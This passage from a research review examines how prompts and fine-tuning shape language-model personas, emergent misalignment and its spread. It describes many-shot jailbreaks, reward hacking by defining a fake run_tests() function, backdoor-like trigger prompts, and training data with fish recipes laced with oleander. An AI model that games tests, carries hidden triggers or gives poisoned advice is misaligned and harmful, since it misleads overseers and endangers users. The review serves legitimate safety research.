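A prior of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6. Six examples add 4.8, which takes the persona just past even odds. A prior of 30% corresponds to −0.85, so two examples are enough to pass even odds. If fine-tuning had raised the prior from 1% to 30%, the same two examples would produce the persona 68% of the time in the fine-tuned model and 5% of the time in the original. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model might think that the two examples had taught the behaviour.

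Diminishing returns make the prior matter more. The number of examples needed to reach even odds is

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If each example carries equal evidence, the rarer persona in the table needs about five times as many examples as the more common one. If *α* were 0.5, it would need about 29 times as many.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on characters that models rarely adopt unprompted: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each character came with 1,000 statements. The in-character answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. For each of 25 block lengths, the team averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, these averages followed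 the predicted S-curve.

They combined the examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. To find the vector, they took the average activity for in-character answers and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. Adding it with strength *m* should change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

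Steering should therefore shift the S-curve sideways, and it did. Steering towards the character reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away increased it. Near the crossover point, a small change in steering or in the number of examples could cause a sudden change in behaviour.

For each character and language model, the team fitted four numbers (*a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*) to 725 averages. They checked the fit by leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting their results from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar overall results. So did Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a character. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that a model already shows readily, such as an interest in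 science.

These fits are very good, but the team held out steering strengths, not block lengths, so the correlations do not show how well the formula extrapolates to longer prompts. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed answers towards 50%, even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. Most importantly, none of these experiments fine-tuned a model. The team used steering to change the prior directly, and it is a further assumption that fine-tuning does the same.

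### Whether fine-tuning changes only the starting odds

If fine-tuning changes only the prior, a model should learn from examples at the same rate afterwards. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already devised a way to test this. For two competing tasks, their formula amounts to

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\rho^{+}}{\rho^{-}}\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{KN}$$

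where $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ are the priors of the right and the wrong task, $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities that each task gives to an example, and *K* measures how efficiently the model uses the examples. Fitting the formula before and after fine-tuning shows which of these numbers have changed.

Researchers trained small models on text from five artificial sources with different statistics, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. A little fine-tuning greatly raised the models' prior for that source but hardly affected what they knew about the other four. More fine-tuning weakened that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered the probabilities for every source, including the preferred one, so it changed much more than the prior.

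They also compared two released versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The later version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still overcame the difference. This supports the idea that ordinary training mostly shifts the prior. However, the comparison only covers training that suppresses a behaviour. Experiments that put example blocks into the prompts of models fine-tuned to *show* a behaviour test the opposite case more directly.

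### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies Bayesian reasoning to the assistants that companies such as Anthropic release. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds talk. The paper compares the model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters, which further training refines.

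Formally, the persona selection model starts with a probability distribution over personas, which the language model learns in pretraining. Each later training example is evidence about the assistant and shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the example's answer. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. According to the post, jailbreaks that use long blocks of examples work because the examples provide overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with every request.

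This view also offers a natural explanation of inoculation prompting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant would write insecure code half the time and a helpful one only once in a thousand answers. Each example of insecure code that the user didn't request then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 500. If the user does request it, both assistants write it about equally often, so the example leaves the odds almost unchanged. The meaning of the request therefore matters, as Tan and colleagues found.

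Some of the evidence comes from models that learn about a character from descriptions, without examples of its speech. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no German answers, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Training had changed the model's predictions about a named character, and the prompt then selected that character.

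Two experiments by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalisation" extend this to characters that the training data never name. In one, training a model to use archaic bird names could lead it to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the US had 38 states. The Bayesian explanation is that most people who used those names lived then. The other experiment trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

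In the Terminator experiment, the year 1984 triggered the opposite of the behaviour the model was trained on, so the model must have used what it had learned about the films before fine-tuning. A theory in which the model identifies a character and then fills in the rest of that character predicts this result, but a theory that ties trained behaviour to recurring features of the training prompts does not.

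#### Difficulties for the account

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strictest version of the idea, that fine-tuning simply is Bayesian updating, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

The results with irrelevant prompts are one problem for this view. In Riché and Warncke's experiments, putting a fixed fact about Venus before each training question suppressed French and playful answers to questions without the fact. Yet a French answer is equally good evidence of a French speaker with or without the fact. A Bayesian could reply that the model also assigned some probability to another hypothesis, that the assistant speaks French only after facts about Venus. The outcome then depends on the priors of the two hypotheses. In the log-odds formula, *b* is the starting point under one particular prompt, and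 Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how far training under that prompt raises *b* under another. Without an independent measure of those priors, the account can be made to fit almost any amount of spread once the results are known.

Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of contradicting correct sums also fits this view poorly, since the model can do it even when its own reasoning has just confirmed the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model portrays an assistant who is knowledgeable but answers no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because it treats them as trick questions. A simpler explanation is that the model is responding to a cue from one part of its training data, and Murray and colleagues demonstrated that kind of cause in Tülu 3.

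In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* side of a conversation. The user promised to flip a coin, where heads would lead to a question about dice and tails to a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the model before assistant training gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The assistant is not speaking when the coin lands, so a belief about its character does not directly explain why the coin favours its preferences.

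### Personas inside the model

If training works by making an existing character more probable, the model should contain some internal trace of that character before training begins. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a prompt that described a cautious one. Because the words were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subject areas and found that the main directions of difference overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

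These directions also controlled emergent misalignment. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Because Nadaf had found the directions using only prompts, these results are good evidence that prompts and training can act on a common internal structure.

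However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, which may be the only reason misalignment didn't spread. The intent behind the data also mattered less than the Bayesian account suggests. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the same code presented as educational, but harmless chat data pushed it further still. After training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of responses, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain insecure version.

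Whether training text is about an assistant may matter as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening single features made up to 62% of responses misaligned, and suppressing them largely restored alignment in misaligned models. Fine-tuning on related documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The persona selection model can explain this difference, because a villain's words in a document are not evidence about how the assistant talks. The Pangolin documents, by contrast, were about an assistant.

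Other results suggest that training changes the characters a model plays, as well as the probability of each one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 73% of answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code instead. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent.

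A single belief that governed every context would also link the narrow behaviour closely to its spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such a link. They varied the settings of fine-tuning and measured how often models showed the trained persona inside and outside the training subject. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be these two rates, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the probit function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The results roughly followed

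$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = k + s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

with much the same line for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mainly moved a model along the line, so it reduced spread mostly by weakening the narrow behaviour. But when they fine-tuned only the later layers, the slope *s* for unsafe behaviour became shallower. Those models learned the narrow behaviour well and spread it less, which is difficult to explain if one belief drives both.

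### Examples and fine-tuning compared inside the model

The claim that examples and fine-tuning act on the same thing can also be tested by comparing their internal effects directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did so in 18 models from seven families. They measured how much each method changes the internal activity *h* for an input *x*, then split the change into two parts:

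$$h_{\text{adapted}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x)$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the average change over all inputs, and $\tilde{F}(x)$ is the remainder for a particular input. A change in the prior does not depend on the question, so it should appear mostly in $\bar{F}$.

LoRA fine-tuning largely behaved this way. Over nine behaviours, such as answering in French or like a pirate, the average change accounted for 71% of the total change, measured by squared length. The team then trained only one fixed vector per layer and added it to every input. On 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, these models scored 74.6% on average, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly selects something a model can already do. The average change explained less of the gain when the model had to learn an arbitrary cipher or word table, which it could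 not have known beforehand.

Four worked examples had a different effect. The table compares them with LoRA adapters trained on the same behaviours. Traits are ways of answering, such as in French or in bullet points, and transformations are simple operations on the input, such as returning its last word. Gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Four examples | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on traits | 0.30 | 0.57 |
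| Share kept with the average change alone | 64% | 87% |
| Share kept without the average change | −25% | 43% |
| Gain on transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Share kept with the average change alone | 46% | 89% |
| Share kept without the average change | −2% | 62% |

The average change was necessary for the examples to work but reproduced less of their effect, so more depended on the particular input. (The trait scores understate what the examples achieved. For the pirate, they reward close agreement with reference answers, and some models talked like a pirate in their own words.)

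The average changes from LoRA and from the examples also pointed in different directions. Their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically no more than 0.04 at any depth for traits and transformations. Even so, the effects of these average changes on the model's activity grew more alike in the late layers, reaching cosines of about 0.43 for traits and 0.53 for transformations. Gröger and colleagues conclude that examples produce behaviour similar to LoRA's, but in a different way.

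The near-zero figure may exaggerate the difference, because it compares the vector that LoRA adds at one layer with the total change the examples have produced by that layer. The later figures compare total changes, which is fairer, and they show partial agreement. But late layers prepare the next word, so any two methods that produce similar answers should partly agree there. The result is compatible with a shared belief late in the network, but it rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which examples and fine-tuning shift the model's internal state in the same direction from the start.

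Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B a much simpler task, sorting pairs of numbers into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". The model learned about equally well from examples in the prompt and from fine-tuning on the same examples. After fine-tuning, its middle-layer activity had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, whereas with examples in the prompt it kept much more detail about the individual numbers. Fine-tuning with LoRA lessened the collapse but did not remove the difference. The task involves no persona, so it cannot test a belief about a speaker, but the result shows that equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal internal states.

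### Whether the formula describes a mechanism

Many processes produce an S-curve, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit one without describing how the model works. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three curves that assume nothing about inference. On their small artificial models, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%. On seven released models, all four curves fitted about equally well. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with Bayesian learning, not as proof of it.

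A stricter test uses what statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen *n* examples, writes *k* more itself and then adds them to its prompt. Its prediction may change in a single run, but for a Bayesian learner the changes must average out to zero, because the new examples contain no outside information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x_{1:n+k}) \mid x_{1:n}\big] = p(y \mid x_{1:n})$$

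*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that predictions met this condition over short runs but drifted from it over longer ones. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, though approximate inference could still describe average behaviour well.

Order effects raise a similar doubt. When Confavreux and colleagues strictly alternated the two labels in the prompt, the model gave every new pair of numbers the same label. A learner that treats examples as interchangeable would ignore their order. A Bayesian can fairly reply that "the labels alternate" is also a hypothesis, and one that the examples fit perfectly, but this again makes the account's predictions depend on which hypotheses one allows.

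*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a mechanism for a related task. Gao and Gao gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. By moving pieces of internal activity between nearly identical prompts, they traced how the models label a new sentence. At each label, about twenty attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text, store the class of the preceding sentence. About ninety later heads match the new sentence to the stored classes and copy the labels at the matching positions.

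This lookup has features that Bayes' theorem does not predict. It operates only if some label has already appeared twice, whereas a Bayesian learner would normally gain something from a single example. Another group of heads works against the most recent label, and disabling those heads nearly triples the models' preference for the right answer. Each lookup head also divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among all matching examples. This limit might be one source of the diminishing returns in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

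Their persona test is itself a labelling task, because every example pairs a statement with yes or no. A model could answer in character by finding similar statements in the prompt and copying their answers, without estimating who is speaking. It could also use this lookup to infer approximately who is speaking, in which case both descriptions would be right. Asking an open-ended question after the same block would help to separate these possibilities. The yes-or-no answers would give the model little to copy, but a belief that the speaker is a narcissist should still affect the reply.

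## The view that spread depends on the model's default persona

The Bayesian account does not predict how far training under one prompt carries over to another, because that depends on priors that nobody has measured. Zhao and colleagues propose predicting this spread from how far the training prompt moves the model from its default persona, which researchers can measure before fine-tuning. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, they assume that the default persona influences the model's answers in every context, even when a prompt gives it another character to play, which they call a local persona. If so, fine-tuning under a prompt that brings out the default should change answers in every context, while fine-tuning under a prompt for a very different character should mainly change the answers the model gives as that character.

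They illustrate the idea with an experiment in which Qwen3-4B had to answer each request with one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. Fine-tuning without a system prompt raised its acceptance of harmful requests from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. When told to accept everything, the original model accepted only 76.1%. Both models thus partly kept their no-prompt behaviour when instructed to do the opposite. Any model that follows instructions imperfectly would show something similar, so this is weak evidence for a shared default persona.

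Better evidence that the default is a distinct state comes from larger models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, then averaged each model's internal activity over each role's answers. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to sober ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. The default assistant was almost at the sober end of this direction, but far from either end of the other main directions. Pushing the activity away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to take on other characters fully.

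### Measuring persona distance and narrowness

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler measure. They run the model on 10,000 passages of web text under a system prompt *s* and record its internal activity *h* at the last token before the answer. The average at layer *ℓ* is the persona vector for that prompt:

$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i)$$

They do the same for the default prompt $s_0$, which has no added system message. The persona distance is then

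$$d(s, s_0) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big[1 - \cos(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a band of middle layers, 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The distance is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction at every layer. Zhao and colleagues chose middle layers because early ones mostly reflect the wording of the prompt and late ones prepare the next word.

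A persona vector computed this way captures any effect a prompt has on the model's activity, whether or not the prompt concerns character. For example, the study computes a distance for a string of random tokens. An older method compares two characters more directly, by taking the difference in average activity between evil and helpful answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) use this method in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, and Bigelow and colleagues computed their steering vectors in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues instead measure activity before the model has written anything.

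They compare this distance with narrowness, the gap between the activation rate under the training prompt and the average elsewhere. For example, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others, so

$$\Delta = 56.0 - 39.4 = 16.6 \text{ points}$$

A difference between percentages can mislead when two models have learned a behaviour to different degrees. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rates inside and outside the training subject follow a straight line on the probit scale. Suppose the same holds between prompts, with a slope of 1 and a constant of −1. A model that shows the behaviour in 50% of answers under its training prompt would then show it in 16% elsewhere, a narrowness of 34 points. With more training, the rates might reach 98% and 85%. The narrowness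 would then be only 13 points, although the relation between prompts had not changed.

### The correlation with distance

The main experiment covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths problems, confirming whatever answer a user proposes, and writing code that handles only the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The characters in the prompts included a secretary, a journalist, an angel and a homunculus created by alchemy.

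The further a prompt was from the default before training, the narrower the behaviour tended to be afterwards. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, corresponding to roughly half and a third of the variation between prompts. (Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default, but their results show the reverse.) The correlation varies between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using the distance only to rank training prompts, not to forecast how far a given behaviour will spread.

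How far a behaviour spreads also depends a lot on the behaviour. After training under a few prompts other than the default, models mentioned goblins in 0.4% of answers under other prompts, but confirmed wrong answers 46.1% of the time. Some of that 46.1% may come from mistakes the original model already made. Still, Mukherjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) spreads easily. In their models it was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers they trained. Persona distance alone does not explain differences between behaviours, because it depends only on the prompt.

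### Which part of the prompt a behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the trained behaviour originates. They ran a fine-tuned model under its training prompt but, at one layer, replaced its activations at chosen positions with the original model's. If the behaviour became rarer, the activations they replaced had helped produce it.

In models that mentioned goblins only under their training prompt, patching the system prompt positions removed much of the habit, while patching the assistant header did little. The opposite was true of the model trained as a helpful assistant, whose habit had spread widely. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models, though the system prompt became more important in the narrower ones. In one case, patching the header at a single layer lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

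Every conversation contains the assistant header, so a behaviour that depends on it can appear under any system prompt. This is a plausible mechanism for wide spread. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header carries the influence of the default persona. But the result is equally compatible with conditionalisation, since the header is also a constant pattern in the training prompts and remains when the system prompt changes.

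### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Correlations between prompts could have many causes, so Zhao and colleagues also tried to change how far a behaviour spreads. They first trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on a behaviour under another prompt. The first stage made the second behaviour less narrow in every combination. When both stages taught goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

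That figure exaggerates the effect. After the first stage alone, models mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, which means much of the spread came directly from that stage. Combinations of different behaviours are more informative. Teaching goblin mentions before sycophancy reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4 and moved the later training prompts closer to the default.

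In a second experiment, they reduced the distance. Their "Playful" prompt is the opening line of the Nerdy prompt from OpenAI's goblin case. They had the model respond to 8,000 web passages without a system prompt, trained it to give the same responses under Playful, and then taught it a new behaviour under that prompt. For comparison, they also trained the model to respond under Playful as it did under other personas, and to respond under one unrelated persona, Echo, as it did under another.

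| First stage | Distance of Playful from default | Narrowness of goblin mentions | Narrowness of sycophancy | Narrowness of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
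| Echo matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching Playful to the default gave the smallest distance and the lowest narrowness for all three behaviours. The same procedure also reduced narrowness with the other two training prompts. These experiments therefore show that a model's training history causally affects how far later behaviours spread.

The reason is less clear. A model that has learned to answer the same way with and without the Playful prompt has, in effect, learned to ignore it. Further training under that prompt then resembles training with no system prompt, so conditionalisation would also predict a wide spread. The size of the change in distance does not explain the results well either. Matching to the default removed 94% of the distance but only about a sixth of the narrowness of goblin mentions. Matching Echo to the amnesiac left the distance almost unchanged,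 yet sycophancy still became 9 points less narrow, so the extra training itself apparently had an effect.

When Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by demonstration under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, it did not spread widely to other contexts. If larger models behave similarly, OpenAI's reuse of goblin answers in later training may have done more to spread the habit than the Nerdy reward did directly.

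### Preserving the default during training

If changes to the default persona make a behaviour spread, protecting the default should confine it. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. With $f_0$ for the original model and $f_\theta$ for the model in training, the objective becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log \frac{f_0(y \mid s_0, x)}{f_\theta(y \mid s_0, x)}\right]$$

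where *y* is an answer that the original model gives to *x* under the default prompt. The first term teaches the behaviour under the training prompt. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities under the default prompt have moved from the original ones. It is zero if they have not moved at all. A cheaper version, called replay, samples answers from the original model under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

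The table shows activation rates after training under "You are a helpful assistant", with and without the KL penalty. Replay gave similar results.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
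| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but the behaviour also became much rarer under prompts that were not used in training, such as one for a noir detective. A shared default persona would explain this, but so would the contrast between prompts, because the model has to learn to behave differently with and without the helpful-assistant sentence, much as it would with a planted backdoor. The results also show that two prompts with very similar personas can end up with very different behaviour. A useful comparison would be to preserve the model's answers under the angel prompt instead. If the default is special, this should reduce the behaviour less under the other prompts.

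Persona-preserving regularisation applies its penalty to a separate prompt, which leaves the model free to change under the training prompt. The trained behaviour there stayed about as strong as without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues instead tested a KL penalty on the training examples themselves. After training on bad medical advice, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, but it also reduced the bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%. The same penalty stopped the model from learning a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Accuracy on one version was 30% with ordinary fine-tuning and zero with the penalty.

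A behaviour that is rare under other system prompts may still appear elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that three common remedies for emergent misalignment (dilution with harmless data, later training on good answers, and inoculation prompting) can leave it intact when the prompt contains cues that resemble the training data. *ContextLift* (2026) reports the same problem with a method close to replay. Mixing general safety data into training on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but adding a single sentence about the subject of the training data then raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Zhao and colleagues tested their penalty under many system prompts but not with such cues.

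#### Reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning test used an environment from *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), in which coding problems have a loophole. According to the problem text, a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. A model can define this function itself, and if the function runs without an error, a wrong solution gets the same reward as a correct one. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt for an expert Python programmer and tested it under four prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

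For this test, they had the model write answers under the default prompt during training and penalised any that the original model would rarely have produced. They compared this with standard reinforcement learning, a KL penalty under the training prompt and an inoculation prompt that described the loophole. The table gives averages over the four test prompts.

| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
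|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 50% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 38% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | less than 0.1% |

With standard training, the model hacked in 53.6% of responses even under the prompt that forbade it. Persona-preserving regularisation almost eliminated hacking and kept the gain in accuracy, whereas the usual KL penalty lost most of that gain. Each method had only three training runs, and accuracy often varied by several points between runs, so the difference in hacking is much more certain than the ranking by accuracy.

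As a test of the Persona Hierarchy Model, however, the result is ambiguous. The penalty should have confined hacking to the programmer prompt, but hacking disappeared there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from sampling the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it. This is plausible because the exploit is rare at first. In *Steering RL Training*, the original Qwen3-4B tried it in only 0.09% of responses, or about once every four updates at 256 responses per update. The result is good evidence that the method can prevent a behaviour from developing, but because hacking never developed, we can't tell how far it would have spread.

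### Distance from the default or distance between prompts

A prompt that is far from the default may also be far from most other prompts. Behaviour trained under it could then fail to spread simply because the test prompts are so different, even if the default has no special role. Results with mismatched prompts in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* support this simpler explanation. Switching from Qwen's built-in system prompt to a plain helpful-assistant prompt weakened emergent misalignment, although both prompts should bring out the default persona.

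Distance between prompts is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why goblin mentions spread more from the helpful-assistant prompt than back to it. Training under that prompt produced them in 39.4% of Qwen3-4B's answers under other prompts, most of which described a particular character or job. Training under prompts further from the default produced them in an average of 0.4% of answers under other prompts, which is too low to allow much spread back to a plain assistant prompt.

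A special default persona is one possible explanation for this asymmetry. The toy model of conditionalisation, $z = b + wp$, offers another if *p* measures how strongly a prompt affects the model. Training then divides the rise in *z* between the general tendency and the prompt in the ratio 1 to $p^2$. With a strong prompt (*p* = 2), the general tendency gets a fifth of the rise of 8, and the activation rate without the prompt is 8%. That rate is 97% with a faint prompt (*p* = 0.25), because the general tendency gets 94% of the rise. Distance from the default, the model's state without an added prompt, may simply be a measure of *p*.

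In an experiment on backdoors, Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice under four fixed prompts. Without regularisation, the narrowness of misalignment was only 8.2 points with the prompt "The session number is 849172." and 39.3 points with a prompt that described a homunculus. A fixed sentence is therefore not enough to confine a behaviour, though one that describes a strange character confines it better. This fits the Persona Hierarchy Model, but the homunculus may just be a stronger cue than a number.

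A more direct test would be to check whether distance from the default still predicts the spread between two prompts after controlling for the distance between them. The grid of training and test prompts already contains suitable data, but the published correlations use only distance from the default.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is evidence that similarity between characters matters even when neither is the default persona. The study fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, on 8,000 short stories. In half of them, a helpful character who is told not to do something starts talking about bees. In the other half, a dismissive character talks about crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. (The study also swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn.) When a system prompt made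 the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one.

The training requests asked for a story and did not set up a dismissive assistant, so the training prompt alone cannot explain where each habit appeared. The content of the training text linked each habit to a kind of character, which a system prompt could later elicit. Adding a character's features to the prompt one at a time, such as sarcasm or a closing sentence in French, mostly made that character's habit more frequent. These results show that a prompt's distance from the default is at most part of the explanation. They do not rule out a shared default persona, since the ordinary assistant still showed some of the dismissive character's habit.

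### Other contexts and larger models

Zhao and colleagues represent a context by a fixed system prompt, so they can compare contexts while keeping the questions and training answers the same. They note that a context can also develop over several turns, or come from a document or the way a user frames a request. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the default persona in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. A conversation that begins without a system prompt can therefore move away from the default, and a measurement taken only at the start would miss this. It is also unclear what would count as the training prompt if every training conversation developed differently.

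In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with rank-32 adapters for a single pass through the data. Lu and colleagues' work suggests that researchers could measure persona distance in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and *Story Imprinting* found similarity effects in GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Neither study tested whether distance from the default persona predicts narrowness at that scale.

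## What a trigger responds to: exact words, format or meaning

Persona distance treats a system prompt as a single unit, so it does not show which part of the prompt a behaviour is attached to. The trigger might be particular words, a layout such as a code template, or a subject, however it is worded. These usually occur together, since a question about fishing will probably contain the word "fish", and a code template is also about programming. To separate them, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, and few experiments manage this completely.

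Dubiński and colleagues ran the widest range of tests. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. Most of their tests use the eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, with 100 answers to each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and coherent answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

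### Meaning: poisoned fish recipes

To test whether a subject can be a trigger, the team wrote recipes that were dangerous only when the user asked for a dish with fish or seafood. One recipe for baked cod, for example, included a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. Recipes for other dishes, such as pierogi or pork adobo, were safe. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for fish.

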